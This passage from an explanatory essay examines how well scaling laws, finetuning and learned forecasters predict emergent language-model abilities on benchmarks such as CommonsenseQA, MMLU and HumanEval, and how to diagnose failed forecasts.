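Finetuning could move the elbow by teaching small models something new or by making them use what they already have. Snell and colleagues say they do not know which, though their additional experiments on MMLU narrow the possibilities a little.

Prefix tuning adapts a model without changing its weights, by putting a short string of trainable numbers in front of the prompt. It hardly moved the elbow, although it improved models that were already past it. Changing the number of solved examples in the prompt from five to none made no meaningful difference either. But LoRA, which finetunes the network while limiting how its weights can change, moved the elbow about as far as full finetuning did, even in its most restricted setting.

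If a tiny adjustment to the weights is enough, finetuning seems unlikely to teach everything MMLU tests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, cites supporting evidence. In the cited work, finetuning improved abilities mainly by strengthening existing circuits, without developing fundamentally new mechanisms.

A natural guess about CommonsenseQA is that the small models already have much of the knowledge and finetuning teaches them to answer by letter. The choice of checkpoints gives this some support. Snell and colleagues normally started with a checkpoint trained on 42 billion tokens, but added earlier ones for benchmarks where full finetuning had already taken that checkpoint well past the elbow. They added three for CommonsenseQA, the earliest trained on 10 billion tokens. Finetuning on the full training set evidently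 brought even a model that early in training close to being able to do the task.

But finetuning on thousands of questions can also teach a model some everyday knowledge. A better test would be to finetune the small models on multiple-choice questions with lettered answers about an unrelated subject, then evaluate them on CommonsenseQA. If the elbow moved just as far, most of the benefit would come from learning the format.

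### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

An overall score at chance may hide trends that a forecaster can find without finetuning, which takes a lot of compute. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, first posted in 2024, tested 56 models from 19 families on six multiple-choice tasks that show emergence. The tasks were MMLU and five from BIG-Bench, including arithmetic and Persian reading questions. They did not test CommonsenseQA.

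They sorted each task's questions by how well the models below the emergence threshold had done on them. They scored each question as −(1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct option divided by the total probability of all the options. A perfect answer scores 0, and an even spread over four options scores −0.56.

On hard questions, models first got worse with scale and later improved. On easy questions, they first improved, then got worse, and then improved again from roughly the threshold onwards. Below the threshold, these opposite trends roughly cancelled. For example, if the score on easy questions falls from −0.30 to −0.40 while the score on hard ones rises from −0.85 to −0.75, the average does not change.

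Wu and Lo turned this into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich, which has four steps:

1. Sort the questions into easy, medium and hard groups, using only models below the threshold.
2. Fit one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, and extend both beyond the threshold.
3. Average the two extended curves to get a forecast for the whole task.
4. Convert the forecast into accuracy with a straight line, also fitted to the models below the threshold.

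On MMLU, the method predicted the coming rise, but an S-shaped curve fitted to the overall accuracies did not. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve also gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration.

These forecasts used some hindsight that a forecaster working before the jump would not have had. Wu and Lo placed the threshold by looking at the complete accuracy curve, so they knew where the rise began when they chose which models to fit. They also chose the flexibility of the fitted curves to match the pattern they had observed. Some of the more flexible curves gave poor forecasts, and one of the MMLU fits failed when they lowered the cutoff from about 3 × 10²² FLOPs to 2 × 10²².

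The explanation for the opposite trends is also uncertain. Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain a distraction. One of their examples is about where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave an average probability of 29% to the option that would be right without the "doesn't", but they gave the same probability to another wrong option, so the example is weak support. In their example of an easy question, small models gave the four options 44%, 30%, 17% and 9%, in the order of the letters. This may reflect knowledge of the answer, or just a bias towards letters at the start of the alphabet. If a small model mostly guesses by letter, some questions will seem "easy" only because the correct option has a letter the model tends to pick.

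Three tasks without emergence, including HellaSwag, did not show the opposing trends after the same sorting, so sorting alone does not always produce them. But when Wu and Lo scored models by the raw probability of the correct option, without dividing by the total across all options, no group of arithmetic or Persian reading questions got worse with scale. Under that score, MMLU performance still stayed flat and then rose sharply.

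### The same ability at different times

Random variation between training runs can also make both methods' forecasts wrong. Snell and colleagues fitted each forecast to checkpoints from a single run, so the elbow might have appeared elsewhere with a different random seed.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) measured this in Pythia, a family of small open models, with ten seeds at each size. In one task, the model saw the numbers 1 to 9, then the same sequence again up to 8, and had to predict 9. The researchers recorded the first training step at which 9 was the model's top prediction.

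The same ability appeared at different points in training depending on the seed. Larger models acquired abilities earlier on average and more reliably. All ten runs learned the repetition task at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but at smaller sizes some runs never did. The task is far simpler than CommonsenseQA, so the spread may be different there. If it is similar, a developer can't reliably forecast one exact elbow and needs a range that includes the variation between runs.

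### Whether such an ability is still emergent

If Snell and colleagues are right about where CommonsenseQA scores start to rise, they have predicted, from small models alone, an ability that those models did not show when prompted. Whether that ability still counts as emergent depends on which part of the 2022 definition one uses.

On one view, a gain can be predictable and still count as emergent. *Emergence* quotes the criterion that Wei and colleagues used for prompted tasks, "random performance until a certain scale", followed by performance well above random. Lettered CommonsenseQA meets that criterion in the OpenLLaMA models, and forecasting the gain does not change the curve. Snell and colleagues use the word this way when they speak of predicting emergent capabilities without treating that as a contradiction. Their forecast also relies on finetuning, which goes beyond "simply" extrapolating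 performance.

The other answer is that the ability is no longer emergent. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) lists unpredictability as one of the concepts that Wei and colleagues added to older definitions of emergence. The formula for the elbow is a kind of scaling law, fitted to small models and extrapolated to larger ones. If it works, the ability was predictable, unless a prediction that uses finetuning doesn't count as predicting an ability "directly" in the sense Wei and colleagues meant.

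If finetuning only brings out an ability the small model already had, the ability was never absent, and the first half of the definition of emergence fails too. The case for calling the ability emergent is stronger if finetuning builds it, because the small model lacked it beforehand.

The first answer fits the evidence on CommonsenseQA better. In the lettered format, the prompted scores are flat and then rise, and no trend in the earlier scores predicted the rise. The case for the second answer rests on a forecast that extrapolated to less than twice the compute and failed when the researchers left out the most advanced checkpoint.

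## How often such forecasts succeed across many tasks

CommonsenseQA is one benchmark, and the ladder covered only eight. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, by three researchers at New York University, reviewed published results on 46 tasks and found that a simple scaling law closely fit the results on 18 of them, or 39%.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) had produced those results and drawn a more hopeful conclusion in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. The two papers' titles contradict each other even though the papers use the same experiments, but both can be right because Gadre and colleagues forecast an average over many tasks, while the 2025 review examined each task separately.

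### What the 39% counts

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They related a model's error rate, the share of questions it gets wrong, to its loss $L$ on C4:

$$\text{Error}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

where $\epsilon$, $k$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. Plotted against $e^{-\gamma L}$ instead of $L$, this curve becomes a straight line. The 2025 review counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to such a line.

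Forecasts failed in different ways on the other 28 tasks. On some, larger models did worse or the trend changed direction. Others had very noisy scores or no visible trend. The last group, which the review calls "breakthrough" tasks, followed an S-shaped curve. The researchers gave no numerical cutoff for a close fit, so another reader might sort the borderline cases differently.

The review assessed how well a formula described all the results, including those of the largest models. It did not hide a target model's score and then try to predict it, so the 39% is also not a success rate for forecasts. Later papers have blurred this difference. Patel and colleagues, for instance, cite the review as finding that only a minority of these scaling laws "extrapolate reliably". The true success rate could be higher, since an S-shaped curve like the ladder's might predict some of the breakthrough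 tasks, or lower, since a formula that fits every known score may still predict the next one wrongly.

In an older study, *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) finetuned small models on nine language tasks, fitted a power law to each task's results, and used it to forecast the score of BERT-Base, a model with 85 million parameters. The power law explained at least 95% of the variation on four tasks, and the forecasts for those four came within 3% of the observed score. On three others, the forecasts missed by 9% to 18%. The forecast for BoolQ was off by only 1%, even though its fit was the worst of the nine. Five of the nine tasks therefore count as successes if judged by forecasts within 3%, but only four if judged by fit.

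### Why an average is easier to forecast

Gadre and colleagues forecast the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from smaller models that together took about a twentieth of its compute. The table gives the size of each miss as a percentage of the observed error rate:

| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
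| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

If a model gets 40% of the HellaSwag questions wrong, a miss of 80% amounts to 32 percentage points. A forecast that far out is useless for that task, yet the average over 17 tasks, HellaSwag among them, came out almost exactly right. (OpenBookQA is not one of the 17.)

Each task's score departs from a smooth curve for its own reasons, and in an average these departures partly cancel. If the departures on $K$ tasks have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the standard deviation of the average is

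$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{K}}$$

With 17 tasks and a $\sigma$ of 10 points, the standard deviation of the average departure is 2.4 points if the departures are independent and 5.0 points if their correlation is 0.2. Averaging does not cancel effects that push all the tasks in the same direction.

A forecast of an average can also fail when the extrapolation is long. The largest model used for the RedPajama forecast had 1.4 billion parameters and about 1/24 of the target's compute. When Gadre and colleagues left that model out of the fit for the error rate, the largest remaining one had about 1/280 of the target's compute, and the forecast missed the average by 10.64% instead of 0.05%. The 0.05% figure must be partly luck, because the same method missed by 3.6% on a smaller model trained on much more text.

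A predictable average doesn't show whether performance on any single task emerges suddenly. Suppose a developer trains eleven models of increasing size and tests them on ten tasks. The smallest model scores 20% on every task, and each larger model scores 80% on one more task than the model before it. The average then rises by 6 points per model, in a perfectly straight line, even though the score on every task stays flat and then jumps. In an average over 17 tasks, a 50-point jump on one task adds only about 3 points, which is easy to mistake for ordinary error.

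The choice of the 17 tasks also removed the most likely candidates for emergence. Gadre and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance, because they wanted to measure "signal, not noise". This filter is sensible for forecasting an average, but it excludes tasks on which every small model scores at about chance, such as MMLU. They report that adding such tasks does not invalidate their results. This is unsurprising, because a task on which all the models score at about chance adds only a constant to the average.

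### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast for a single ability is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4's training run ended, OpenAI recorded its predictions of how well the model would do on HumanEval, a set of problems that require writing short Python programs. It used only models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, which is a much longer extrapolation than the ladder's.

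For a model with training compute $C$, OpenAI fitted

$$-\,\overline{\log(\text{pass rate})} = \alpha\,C^{-k}$$

where the bar means an average over problems. It sorted the problems into six groups by how well the smaller models had done on them. The published chart, for the third-easiest group, shows a very accurate forecast. OpenAI says that the other groups went almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

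OpenAI made the forecast easier by leaving out the 15 hardest problems and fitting only to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. Every small model therefore already had some of the ability, and GPT-4's gain on those problems was not emergent by either half of the 2022 definition. The forecast did not cover the 15 excluded problems, where the small models could have lacked the ability.

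The forecasts also predict the average log pass rate, which differs from the average pass rate that people usually quote. A model that solves one problem 1% of the time and another 81% of the time has the same average log pass rate as a model that solves both 9% of the time, but its average pass rate is 41% rather than 9%. Grouping problems by difficulty reduces this ambiguity, because pass rates within a group should be more alike.

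Outsiders cannot repeat the test because OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute. OpenAI said it hoped to register forecasts for more abilities before future training runs, and it hoped other developers would do the same.

The report also describes a reversed trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 did well, so a line through the smaller models' scores would have wrongly predicted a further decline. OpenAI took this as evidence that some abilities "remain hard to predict". The evidence is weaker than it looks because the smaller models on the chart include models OpenAI already offered to customers, and they do not appear to be scaled-down versions of GPT-4. A difference in training could have reversed the trend as easily as a difference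 in scale.

### Changes of set-up that change the trend

The 2025 review also compared the results of Gadre and colleagues with those of DataDecide, which had tested ten of the same tasks. To put both sets of results on the same axis, the researchers measured the C4 loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters.

CommonsenseQA's trend changed direction in the results of Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean scaling law in DataDecide. Guessing by small models is unlikely to explain the difference, because CommonsenseQA is among the 17 tasks on which at least one small model had clearly beaten chance. The testing software used by Gadre and colleagues gave each question fewer answer options, which raises the chance level above 20%. The two projects also differed in their prompts, answer formats and model designs. The review did not vary these one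 at a time, so it does not show which mattered.

BoolQ showed no visible trend in DataDecide, where the models covered only a small range of loss, but it did show one over the wider range that Gadre and colleagues covered.

A third change affected only the horizontal axis, leaving the models and their answers the same. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on RedPajama did better than models trained on C4 at the same loss when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code instead, the order reversed. This is probably because C4 consists of English text, so a model trained on it predicts code worse than its general ability would suggest. Its CoQA score is then high relative to its loss on code.

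The cause can be as ordinary as a faulty answer key. An early version of the same testing software had one for Social IQa, and Gadre and colleagues used that version for at least some of their experiments, so the 2025 review left Social IQa out of its analysis. Anyone who plotted those scores without knowing about the error could have mistaken its effect for an effect of scaling.

### Forecasts from partial training runs

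Two methods from 2026 do better than the usual formulas, but both look at the target model's own early results.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes NeuNeu, a small neural network that predicts how accuracy curves continue. It was trained on data from 144 DataDecide runs, each tested on 66 tasks. For a new run, NeuNeu takes the accuracies from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the language model assigns to individual tokens of a test text, then predicts the remaining accuracies. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves fitted to each task. On CommonsenseQA, the errors were 2.6 and 4.7 points.

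The logistic curves had the advantage of receiving the model's true loss at the later date, but they did not receive the run's early accuracies. Those accuracies are not enough by themselves, because a general-purpose forecaster of learning curves that also received them did only about as well as the logistic curves. NeuNeu's training on other language models seems to explain its improvement, most of which remained when the researchers removed the token probabilities.

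The 66 tasks are less varied than they may seem. They appear to be nine benchmarks plus each of MMLU's 57 subjects, since weighting the published errors that way reproduces both averages. MMLU accuracy varied so little that always guessing the training runs' average gives an error of 3.9 points, hardly worse than the logistic curves' 3.6. CommonsenseQA is a better test, because the same guess misses by 8.8 points. On BoolQ, even NeuNeu missed by 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for that guess.

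Patel and colleagues forecast the final accuracy of OLMo 3 7B on ten benchmarks, using only checkpoints from the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps. They compared their scores, based on how well the model predicts worked solutions, with two simpler predictors. One was loss on web text. The other was an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute, an approach they take from a 2024 paper by Owen. Counting a miss of up to 3 points as a success gives:

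| Forecast based on | Average error | Successes | Error on CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of worked solutions | 2.4 points | 7 of 10 | 0.4 points |
| Loss on web text | 5.9 points | 4 of 10 | 2.3 points |
| Compute | 5.5 points | 3 of 10 | 12.9 points |

With a tolerance of 5 points, the numbers of successes rise to nine, five and five. Even the best method missed by 7 points on OpenBookQA, where the compute curve was almost exactly right. These results all come from one training run, so a different run could easily change the counts. Patel and colleagues say it remains open whether the regularity they rely on also holds across model sizes.

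### Whether a learned forecast rules out emergence

Suppose NeuNeu predicts the large model's score on a task where every formula fails. Whether the ability is still emergent depends on what information the prediction required.

One could treat the target's early checkpoints as smaller models, since they have had less training compute. By that measure, NeuNeu extrapolates at most fivefold, from a fifth of the run to the end. A developer could use such a forecast to stop a disappointing run, but only after choosing the model's size and paying for a fifth of its training. The forecast doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the score from separate, smaller models before the run began.

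NeuNeu also learns from more than 9,000 accuracy curves from other runs. This works well if the new model resembles earlier ones. But if no model has shown an ability before, no earlier curve shows it rising, and this is the case that worried people about emergence in 2022.

The researchers tested NeuNeu on 13 of the 66 tasks, chosen at random and withheld from its training. Its error was slightly lower on these than on the rest. However, if 57 of the 66 tasks were MMLU subjects, about 11 of the 13 would have been too, and NeuNeu would have trained on dozens of similar subjects. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well NeuNeu would forecast a new kind of ability.

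If only NeuNeu succeeded, that would therefore show that the score was predictable from the early part of the run and a record of comparable models. The ability could still be emergent relative to extrapolation from smaller models' scores. To rule that out, a learned forecaster would have to predict a larger model's score without seeing any of that model's results. The prediction would count even if nobody understood how the network made it, because the argument about emergence requires only that the prediction succeed.

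### Finding out why a forecast failed

When a forecast fails, a mistake is the easiest explanation to rule out. Someone can read a sample of the questions and the answer key, confirm that all the models saw the same prompts, and check that training finished properly. Ivgi and colleagues found several pretraining runs whose loss was higher than the trend from other model sizes predicted. Their software had stopped these runs too early, and further training brought the loss down to the predicted value.

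Noise can also make a forecast miss. Ivgi and colleagues finetuned each model five times per task and resampled the results to see how much the fitted line moved. A forecaster can compare the miss with that uncertainty and with the variation between repeated runs of the target model. If each has a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between forecast and result has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a miss of 4 points is unremarkable. Repeating the target run is usually too expensive, but its last few checkpoints roughly show the variation.

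When a formula is wrong, the small models' results tend to deviate from it in a pattern. If the scores lie above a fitted straight line at both ends and below it in the middle, the true trend is curved. The forecaster can then fit several formulas to all but the largest of the small models and see which best predicts the largest one's score. A more flexible formula can predict worse. In the NeuNeu comparison, a "broken" scaling law, which allows the trend to change partway, missed by 5.2 points on CommonsenseQA, half a point more than the plain logistic curve.

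Sometimes the smallest models don't follow the same curve as the larger ones. When Ivgi and colleagues dropped models with a single layer, the fitted curve explained 92% of the variation on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, up from 80%, and the forecast error for BERT-Base fell from 12% to 8%. On BoolQ, dropping those models made the fit worse. Removing points until the forecast matches the known result would defeat the purpose of forecasting, so the forecaster has to justify the cut from the small models alone.

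Testing models over too narrow a range of scales can hide a real trend, as it did for BoolQ in DataDecide. If accuracy rises by one point with each doubling of compute and the models span two doublings, the total rise is only two points, so an uncertainty of two points on each score will often make the curve look flat. Adding more models within the same range helps only slowly. Adding a few much smaller or larger models usually works better, provided that the smaller ones score above chance.

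The remaining possibility is that the trend really changed between the small models and the target. To check, a developer can train one or two models of intermediate size on the same text, repeat each training run at least once, and test the models with the same prompts. If their scores follow the old trend up to some size and then leave it in every run, neither bad luck nor a mismatched target explains the miss. Intermediate models also show whether the score left the trend suddenly or gradually. However, they are expensive, since each training run of a model with a tenth of the target's compute adds a tenth to the bill.
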